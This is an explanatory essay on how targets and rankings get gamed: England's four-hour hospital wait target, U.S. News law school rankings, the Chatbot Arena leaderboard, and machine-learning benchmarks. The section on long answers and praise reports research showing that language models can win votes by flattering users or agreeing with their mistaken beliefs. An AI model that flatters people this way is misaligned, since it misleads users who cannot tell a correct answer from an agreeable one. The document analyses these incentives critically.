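The target brought both shorter waits and more admissions, and either could have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients and found that deaths fell most where waits had shortened most, but not where admissions had risen most. They acknowledged in a VoxEU article that this comparison doesn't prove cause. An average reduction of 21 minutes in waiting also seems small to explain a fall of one seventh in deaths. But a few very ill patients may have waited far less, and the pressure of the target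 may have improved care in ways that waiting times don't measure.

A study of more than five million patients admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018 found higher death rates among those who waited more than five hours. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. The link may not be entirely causal, because hospitals might keep certain kinds of patient waiting longer. The average wait in the study was already just under five hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*.

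Australia also introduced a four-hour rule, first in Western Australia in 2009 and then more widely. A study of 16 hospitals there found less crowding, but Open Forum reports that the rule's effect on deaths remained unsettled. England's result may therefore depend on how its hospitals worked before the target or on how hard the government pushed them to meet it.

### The target in 2025 and 2026

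England's official standard is still that 95 per cent of emergency department patients should be admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours, but its hospitals last met it in 2015. In 2019 the health service tested a replacement measure, the average wait, at 14 hospital trusts. An average has no cut-off for staff to rush to meet, but the government kept the four-hour standard.

NHS England, which runs the health service, has since set lower interim goals. It asked for 78 per cent by March 2026, and in October 2025 it published a plan to reach 82 per cent by March 2027. In most months of 2025, hospitals dealt with about three-quarters of patients in time. The estimate of 14 per cent fewer deaths comes from years when compliance was much higher, so the target may not have the same effect now. About a quarter of patients now wait more than four hours, and after that point the target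 gives staff no further reason to hurry.

### How a crude target could do both

The four-hour limit is crude. It applies to a sprained ankle and a suspected stroke alike, and no illness becomes dangerous at exactly 240 minutes. But the wait itself affects the patient, whereas a test score is only a proxy, which a teacher can raise without teaching the child anything. A hospital that gets a patient out of a crowded corridor sooner has done that patient some good, even if a manager ordered it for the sake of the figures. Where hospitals improved the figures without shortening the wait, as they did with the ambulance queues, that benefit disappeared.

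The effect of a target also depends on what people would have done without it. A doctor who spends another half hour with one patient can see the benefit, but hasn't met the people in the waiting room who have to wait longer. If doctors were giving too little weight to delay, a rule that overrode their judgement could improve care on average and still lead to bad decisions in particular cases. Similarly, American schools may have given too little time to mathematics before they were held accountable for test scores.

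The hospital target's most common distortion, unnecessary admissions, was fairly safe. An unnecessary admission costs money and takes up a bed, but it keeps the patient under observation. If sending doubtful cases home had been the easiest way to meet the four-hour target, patients could have died as a result.

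## Public rankings of law schools and of chatbots

The magazine U.S. News & World Report cannot dismiss American law school deans the way the English government could dismiss hospital managers who missed waiting-time targets, but deans have lost their jobs over its annual ranking. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder called deans' fear of this "warranted" in an interview excerpted in Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al Qaeda to Attack* (2016). Even deans who think the ranking worthless cannot ignore it, because applicants use it to choose a school and university presidents use it to judge deans.

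Espeland and Sauder present their explanation in an article, "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007), and a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). For one of their articles they interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*. The book draws on more than 200 interviews, including some with students, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. Interviews are good evidence of what administrators did and how they explained it, but much weaker evidence of how much law schools as a whole changed.

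### One scale for every school

Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. One law school may train public defenders for a rural state, while another trains corporate lawyers for New York. The ranking turns this difference in kind into a gap of, say, 60 places.

U.S. News did this by scoring every school on about a dozen measures, putting the scores on a common scale and adding them up with fixed weights. For years, reputation among academics counted for 25 per cent and results on the LSAT, the entrance test, for 12.5 per cent. A school could therefore offset a reputation score one standard deviation below average with LSAT results two standard deviations above average. The weights set this trade-off, but readers can't see it from the final rank alone.

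Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Suppose twenty schools in the middle of the table have total scores spread evenly between 50 and 52 points. A school that gains half a point moves up about five places, though its students would notice no change. Between 1996 and 2003, a school's rank affected both where applicants chose to go and whom the school admitted. A chance difference in rank could therefore lead to a real difference between two schools' students.

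### How last year's rank affects this year's reputation

The magazine measures academic reputation with a survey in which four people at each law school, including the dean, rate nearly 200 schools from 1 to 5. Nobody knows that many schools well. Thomas Brennan, a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, once asked about a hundred lawyers to rank ten law schools. They placed Penn State's near the middle, although Penn State had no law school at the time.

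The easiest guide for academics rating an unfamiliar school is its current rank. If a school falls ten places after one bad year of employment figures, some of them may remember the lower rank the next autumn and give the school a 2 instead of a 3. Some applicants with high test scores may also go elsewhere. Both changes lower the school's next overall score, even if its employment figures have fully recovered. Espeland and Sauder call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

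A school's reputation could also follow its rank because both reflect its quality. Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman tried to separate the effect of rank from that of quality in a 2010 study of American universities and colleges. They found that a published rank affected later ratings by other institutions, even after they allowed for earlier ratings and changes in measured performance. They didn't study law schools, but law professors rating distant schools are in much the same position as the raters in the study.

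### Where the money and the effort went

Schools spent heavily on whatever the formula rewarded, in what the ABA Journal's report calls a kind of "arms race". They mailed glossy brochures to academics who might fill in the survey. They also moved financial aid from students who needed it to applicants with high LSAT scores. Higher Ed Dive, in a summary of the book, reports that this preference for test scores reduced black and Latino enrolment and increased aid to wealthier white and Asian applicants.

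The magazine used the median LSAT score, so admitting a student with a higher score helped a school only if it raised the median. If a class has a median of 160, replacing a student who scored 150 with one who scored 159 leaves the median unchanged, while replacing the same student with one who scored 161 can raise it. Chicago's teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark for the same reason, since a pupil's improvement counted only if it brought the score up to that mark.

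The ranking also changed the jobs of law school staff. Careers staff who had advised students on finding work now spent much of their time tracing graduates and asking whether they were employed, because the magazine could count an unreachable graduate against the school. Admissions officers had less freedom to admit someone with an unusual background and a poor test score.

Schools also manipulated the figures used in the rankings. Some moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of the median score until the late 2000s, or admitted them a year later as transfers. Some asked professors to take leave in the spring, because the magazine counted teachers in the autumn. In 2005 the New York Times reported that the University of Illinois had valued its subscriptions to legal databases at $8.78 million in its spending figures, though it paid around $100,000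 for them. A few schools lied, including Villanova and Illinois, which both acknowledged in 2011 that they had reported false admissions figures.

Employment figures were easy to inflate because almost any job counted. The magazine and the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, later tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. In an interview reproduced in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Sauder called it "a continual game" and said he thought schools would find a way around each improvement. But the stricter rules also gave applicants better information, and an applicant with no lawyers in the family had few other ways to compare schools.

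### The withdrawal of 2022

In November 2022 Yale, which U.S. News & World Report had ranked first for more than thirty years, said it would stop supplying data to the magazine. Its dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid. Harvard did the same that day, and twelve of the top fourteen schools eventually withdrew. Espeland and Sauder discussed Yale's announcement in an interview with Good Authority.

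U.S. News ranked the schools anyway. The American Bar Association requires law schools to publish their admissions, employment and bar exam figures, so the magazine switched to that data and changed its formula. The table shows the main weights before and after.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
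| Entrance test scores | 11.25% | 5% |
| Undergraduate grades | 8.75% | 4% |
| Employment ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |
| Spending per student | 10% | none |

The new formula removed some of the worst incentives. A school no longer gained by spending more per student, and a graduate in a public-interest fellowship funded by the school now counted fully as employed. Jobs and bar results are also closer than reputation to what students want from a law school. But people who do well on the LSAT tend to do well on the bar exam, so schools still have an indirect reason to pay for high scorers.

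Ranks also became less stable, because employment now counted for a third of the total and employment rates vary by chance. In a class of 150 graduates with an employment rate of 90 per cent, chance alone typically moves the rate by two or three percentage points from year to year. In 2024 the magazine began to average two years of results.

It is harder to tell whether schools changed whom they admit, because applications to American law schools rose by nearly a fifth for entry in 2025, which would have raised test scores regardless of what the formula rewarded. The schools that withdrew were still ranked because the necessary figures were already public, and Yale shared first place with Stanford in 2023.

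### How votes on chatbots become ratings

Chatbots also have an influential public ranking, Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's previous rank can't influence the voter in the way that a law school's previous rank influences a law professor filling in a survey.

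The overall rating still combines votes from visitors who want very different things, such as a working program or a poem for a retirement party.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate players in games and sports. It gives each model a strength, $\pi$, and treats the chance that model A beats model B as

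$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

Suppose A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1. A should then win 75 per cent of their contests. If C has a strength of 0.5, B should beat C two times in three. Even if A and C have never met, the formula predicts that A will win 3/3.5, or about 86 per cent, of their contests. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

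The site publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, on which the same gap in points always means the same chance of winning. A model rated 1500 should beat one rated 1400 about 64 per cent of the time. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4 per cent of the time.

A prediction about A and C is reliable only if voters keep asking similar questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of the site's questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. The operators had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, often without announcing it. A model good at Russian might have kept a low rating because the operators had almost stopped showing it before many Russian speakers began voting.

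### Llama 4

In early April 2025 Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place. Users were puzzled, because the model they could download seemed worse than several ranked below it. The likely reason, reported in the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which the public didn't have. That version's answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The released version came thirty-second when the leaderboard's operators tested it.

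Singh and colleagues found that Meta had also tested many versions in private, with 27 anonymous variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025. They found ten from Google between January and March. A company could see the results of all its variants and publish only one. The researchers identified the variants by asking each anonymous model who had made it, a method they describe as approximate. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and the study grew out of their frustration with how the site had treated one of those models.

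### The best of ten

Private testing can raise a company's score even if its variants are all equally good. Suppose a company enters ten variants with a true rating of 1200, and each receives 1,000 votes. The standard error in each variant's share of contests won is about 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. Some variants will score above 1200 by luck and others below, so if the company publishes the highest score, it is publishing the score of the luckiest variant.

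Statisticians can calculate how much luck adds, on average, to the best of several scores if the errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column below assumes a standard error of 11 points.

| Variants tested | Average error of the best, in standard errors | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The best of the ten would appear at 1217 on average. A competitor with a single entry and a true rating of 1210 would usually rank below it, despite having the better model.

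Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. That is correct, and two identical models should differ by about that much. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that may publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

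The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 simulated variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The two results can't both be true of the same simulation. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

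LMArena also argued that the error shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model keeps its 1,000 lucky votes and then collects 2,000 new ones, an excess of 17 points falls to about 6. But the company may already have received a week of press coverage for the early lead.

More votes don't remove the effect if the variants really differ. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some tests, and these scored 1097 and 1059. A company with 27 such versions can find the one that voters like best, and that version will keep its advantage. LMArena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it does depends on how closely voters' preferences match what people need from a chatbot.

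### Who gets to see the questions

A company can also see from every contest what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. On some days the site showed a single Google or OpenAI model in 34 per cent of contests, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3 per cent. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

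LMArena also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8 per cent of the data, and gave 40.9 per cent instead. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding the published paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 per cent.

Old questions are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the questions the researchers' models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came back word for word the following month. To find out what a developer could gain from such data, the researchers trained three copies of a model on different mixtures and tested each copy on ArenaHard, 500 questions from the site. Another AI model judged the answers against those of an older Meta model.

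| Share of training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy with the most data from the site won more than twice as often, but none of this gain carried over to the exam. Similarly, Texas pupils gained far more on the state's test than on the national one. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes and so can't show what would happen on the leaderboard, which is a fair criticism of the size of the gain. The experiment also shows what a company could do with the data, but there is no direct evidence that Google or OpenAI did it.

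### Long answers, headings and praise

The site's operators had already found that voters respond to style. In August 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added the length and formatting of the answers to the rating formula. In a simplified version with length alone, the chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma d)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the logarithm of a model's strength, *d* is how much longer A's answer is, in standard deviations, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. They estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.25. If two equally strong models meet and one writes an answer one standard deviation longer, it should win 56 per cent of the time, as if its rating were 43 points higher. Headings, lists and bold type had much smaller effects.

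After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, small models from OpenAI and xAI, dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The operators made the adjusted ranking the default in 2025. They also published a version that adjusts for emoji and a positive tone, which voters also liked.

These corrections may penalise a model for being thorough. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and a formula based only on length can't distinguish them from padded ones. The corrections also adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure.

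Flattery is difficult to measure. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief over a correct one. A voter who doesn't know the right answer can't penalise a model for getting it wrong. The study covered people's preferences in general, so it doesn't show that anyone trained a model to flatter Arena's voters. The conversational version of Llama 4 is the clearest known case of a company tailoring a model to the site.

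### Arena in 2026

The academic project became a company in April 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Arena raised $150 million that month at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and Preqin records another $200 million in October. Arena sells evaluation services to the companies it ranks.

After the dispute, LMArena (2025) published a new policy in September. Any developer may now test several variants in private, if the site has room. LMArena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, and it promises a public list of retired models. These rules deal with most of the luck involved in picking the best of ten variants. But a developer can still withdraw a variant and keep its result private, even though Singh and colleagues' main request was that the site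 publish every score.

Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), an Iranian agency's report, describes how Arena also began to check the factual claims in answers in 2026. The site reports factual accuracy alongside voters' preferences, which helps address the problem of people voting on answers when they can't tell whether they are true. By August the text ranking was based on more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models, and Arena published a range of possible ranks for each model.

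The top models now have very similar scores. In the last full week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1501. The formula gives the leader only about a 54 per cent chance of beating the tenth model. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary, lists no OpenAI model in that top ten, but OpenAI had four of the top ten on Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, where Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth. A developer's standing therefore depends heavily on which kinds of question a ranking combines.

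Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools in 2006 and argued that competing rankings weaken the influence of any single ranking. A business school that does badly in one can advertise its place in another. Chatbot developers have a similar choice, since Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* also ranks models by users' votes.

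## How benchmarks changed machine-learning research

Arena relies on votes because tasks such as writing a retirement poem have no answer key. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, have mostly used questions with known answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of this kind of benchmark: a problem, such as reading handwritten digits; data split into training and test sets; a metric, usually the share of correct answers; and a public leaderboard.

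The split matters because a program can memorise its examples. One that simply stored thousands of digits with their labels would get all of those right and might fail on the next one. Researchers therefore keep the test examples out of the training and score the program only on them. If a program gets a share *p* of *n* test examples right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

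The standard error of a score of 80 per cent is 0.4 percentage points on a test of 10,000 examples and 7.3 points on a test of 30. Two laboratories with the same data can compare their programs without trusting each other, and a funder can compare them without understanding either program.

### The speech contests

For decades, the main American funder of AI had no such measure. In 1963 the military research agency DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 2.2 million dollars with few conditions, under a director whose rule was to fund people, not projects. According to an official history cited in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), even in the 1980s DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. At meetings they watched speakers for sweat and nervousness, and watched how the other grant holders reacted.

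By the late 1980s AI had disappointed its investors and lost much of its funding. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team's program would transcribe the same recordings, which no team had heard before, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. All the teams had to share their methods. The arrangement became known as the common task framework.

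Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987 between two programs. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, used handwritten rules. The other, from the company BBN, was a statistical model that calculated which words had most probably produced a given sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. When DARPA invited five more teams the next year, it beat the rule-based program easily.

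Counting correct words was a crude measure. A program was penalized as much for missing "the" as for missing "not", though only missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. One researcher complained that being scored this way was like being back in first grade. But the measure settled a dispute that years of argument had not, and a manager with no training in linguistics could understand the result.

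### ImageNet

Benchmarks soon spread beyond DARPA. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers began to expect a new method to beat the best published score, and conferences made this almost a requirement for acceptance.

The most influential benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labelled with the objects in them. It was the basis of an annual competition from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. It was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections adjust during training. Its design closely resembled a 1989 network that had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet had eight layers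 and 60 million adjustable numbers, and its developers could train it because they used graphics chips made for video games.

Research on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, grew enormously from 2013. Researchers found that scaling, which means using larger networks and more data, raised their benchmark scores fairly reliably.

### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, comparing it to growing a single crop, which can be very productive at the expense of diversity. They begin their explanation with careers, arguing that if a researcher needs a record score to publish, the safest plan is to improve the current record holder slightly. A new approach might take years to become competitive and would produce few publications in that time.

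Money then strengthened the pattern, because only large companies could pay for the biggest networks, and they preferred a predictable gain to an uncertain one. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, but that nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

In the 1990s researchers also cared about qualities other than a program's final score. They often published learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. If one program reaches 90 per cent with 1,000 examples and another needs a million to reach 92, a learning curve shows the first program's advantage, but a table of final scores ranks the second higher. Such tables have largely replaced the curves. Researchers also used to value programs that were small enough to understand or that came with a mathematical guarantee, and large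 neural networks have neither quality.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues that benchmarks and large neural networks each encouraged the use of the other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to interpret that reviewers had little except benchmark scores to judge them by.

The main numerical evidence comes from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences. Koch and Peterson searched them for terms linked to five approaches to AI and estimated how many papers on each came out over time. The number on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers on the other approaches stayed roughly level. In a fast-growing field, a steady number of papers is a shrinking share of the total. If 100 papers a year use a method while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000, the method's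 share falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

### Many papers, few datasets

Researchers also concentrated on a small number of tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined papers from 2015 to 2020 listed on Papers With Code, a public catalogue. For each task, such as recognising faces, they measured how unevenly researchers used the available datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

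$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where *n* is the number of datasets, $x_i$ the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, and $\bar{x}$ the average. The coefficient is 0 if they use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have this value if researchers used one of them 68 times and each of the others 8 times.

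After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.11 in five years. The rise was smaller in work on language. Across the whole catalogue, datasets introduced by researchers at twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

Many of these datasets were made for other tasks. Only about 7 per cent of papers on generating images tested their programs on a dataset designed for that purpose. Reusing an existing dataset saves money and makes results comparable, but any flaw in a popular one then affects much of the field. Researchers working on face recognition relied mainly on eight datasets, several of which underrepresent women and people with darker skin. A program can score well on such a dataset and still often misidentify people in these groups.

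### How far the forest comparison holds

A spruce plantation replaces the beech wood that stood on the same ground, but the field of AI grew as deep learning expanded. Older methods were crowded out mainly in their share of attention, and work on them continued at about its previous level. Millions of people who analyse data still use decision trees and other methods from the 1990s. A forester must wait 140 years to get old oaks back, but a researcher can pick up a neglected method by reading about it, though perhaps without the practical skill of those who once worked on it.

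The timing also makes it hard to blame benchmarks alone. DARPA ran its first contest in 1987, and over the next 25 years several families of methods competed and went in and out of fashion. The field narrowed only after 2012, when cheap graphics chips, huge datasets and corporate money arrived together. Koch and Peterson's account includes all three. A benchmark that rewards accuracy leaves many methods in use until one becomes clearly more accurate than the rest.

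Benchmarks have also helped outsiders. The statistical speech model was an outsider in 1987, and neural networks had fallen out of favour in the years before AlexNet. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept it. These cases are good evidence against the claim that benchmarks always favour the established method. But benchmarks don't help an approach that would need ten years of poor scores before it overtook the leader, and nobody knows how many such approaches there were.

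One of the more visible losses is in understanding why methods work. In a 2017 conference speech accepting a prize for earlier work, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network, answered that refusing a method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost keys only under the street lamp. Biology later gave support to both views. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well that it largely solved a famous problem, but biologists understand little better than before how proteins fold into those shapes.

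Planted spruce also suffered because one drought could damage so much of it at once. The equivalent in research would be if scaling stopped working and few people knew how to do anything else. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, thought the returns from scaling had been diminishing for years. Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021, and developers have made large gains since, partly by scaling further. The risk may be real, but its size is hard to judge because no such failure has happened yet.

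### A second ImageNet

If thousands of researchers compete on the same test pictures for years, they may end up with programs that suit those pictures and do worse on others. Recht, the critic of alchemy, tested this with Roelofs and two other colleagues in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set by repeating the steps that had produced the old one. They took photographs from the same website, from about the same years, and paid online workers to check them under the same instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of programs on 10,000 of the new pictures. The table shows some of the results, with one guess allowed per picture.

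| Program | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

Every program did much worse, but the order hardly changed. To find out why the scores fell, Recht and colleagues divided the difference in error rates into three parts:

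$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here *L* is an error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the much larger supplies of pictures the sets came from. The first part is the effect of tuning programs to the old pictures, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two supplies, and the third is chance.

With 10,000 pictures, chance can explain a difference of about one point in either direction. Tuning should have affected the newest programs most, because their designers had the most old results to learn from, but these programs tended to lose slightly less. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, for example, grew from 26.4 points on the old test to 28.2 on the new one. The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the programs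 scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a reason for the extra difficulty. Recht's team had matched the two sets by how often workers agreed that a picture showed the named object. Only a few workers judged each picture, so some unclear pictures scored high by luck and entered the new set. After correcting for this, Engstrom's team could account for all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop.

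A decade of competition on one public test had therefore produced real progress, the opposite of what happened with the Texas school test. One reason may be that competitors had to publish a method that learned from a common set of training pictures, whereas teachers could drill pupils on questions very similar to the next year's.

### Rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt generalises from such results in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, where he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because in theory they shouldn't have worked. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away and use it rarely. Instead, they put their test sets on the internet, where people downloaded them millions of times.

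His explanation is that a ranking can be correct even when the scores are wrong. A tape measure with the first two centimetres missing gives every child the wrong height but still shows who is tallest. A correct ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but a hospital that needs to know how often a program will miss a tumour needs an accurate score.

The defence also depends on the new test closely copying the old one. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to value ideas above leaderboard gains, cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winner depends on which tests the organisers happen to pick. It adds that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report.

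### Practising for the type of test

Most of the programs in the ImageNet study had learned from the same pictures, but developers of language models each choose their own training text, and some include far more exam-style questions than others. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt examined the consequences in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024).

A contaminated model has seen the actual test questions, whereas a model trained on the test task has seen many others of the same kind, like a pupil who has worked through practice papers. Such training breaks no rule and may make the model more useful. But it distorts the ranking as well as the scores, because some models have had this training and others haven't.

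The three researchers tested more than fifty publicly downloadable models on a multiple-choice knowledge exam and on school mathematics problems. Among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, those released after November 2023 did better. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on each type of task and retested them, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. The newer models seem to have been better prepared for these tests rather than more capable in general for their size.

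Giving all models equal practice is a good way to compare how they were built. It is less useful for a customer, who will use the model as sold and may not care where its skill came from. Outsiders also can't retrain a model unless its developer allows it.

### New questions

Testing models on new questions is a simpler check, and works the same way as the audit tests in American schools. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

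Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test. But fresh questions of the same type can't reveal whether a model was trained on the test task, because a model that has practised thousands of school problems will do well on new ones too. To detect that, an examiner has to change the form of the question, as Koretz's team did with its third test.

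Some benchmarks now get new problems regularly. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, has 30 new problems a year for talented school pupils, and developers have adopted it as a test for their models. Each year's set stays fresh only until the problems and their solutions spread online. The test is also so short that small differences in score mean little. By the formula above, a model that solves 80 per cent of 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is roughly the size of a two-problem lead. Running the model many times averages out the randomness in its answers, but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the examiners' choice of problems.

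### What the tests claim to measure

New benchmarks can still measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but lacked a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell real differences from chance.

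Their review uses AIME as an example. Pupils sit the exam without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle. A model that does well may still fail on the same problems with awkward numbers, and a score presented as evidence of mathematical reasoning would not reveal this failure.

### Which scores developers show

Companies now announce most new models in blog posts and press releases rather than reviewed papers, and they choose which scores to include. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent appeared in the announcement of only one model.

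Many of the benchmarks were rarely used, but a few were very common. AIME 2025 appeared in about 47 per cent of the announcements, and roughly three-quarters included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge. This pattern can exist alongside the concentration that Koch and colleagues found, even though the two look like opposites.

Letting companies choose which benchmark results to report makes comparison unreliable even if every number is true. Suppose two models have the same average score on 20 benchmarks, and each is ahead on ten. Each company can publish an accurate chart of the ten where its own model leads. Baack and colleagues recorded only the results companies chose to highlight, so they can't show how often this happens or which results a company left out.

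Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of programming, but only 54 per cent of the announcements that used it did so. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had helped to create.

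None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias. Baack and colleagues left out the separate technical documents where companies usually report such tests, so the absence is evidence about how companies advertise, not about what they test.

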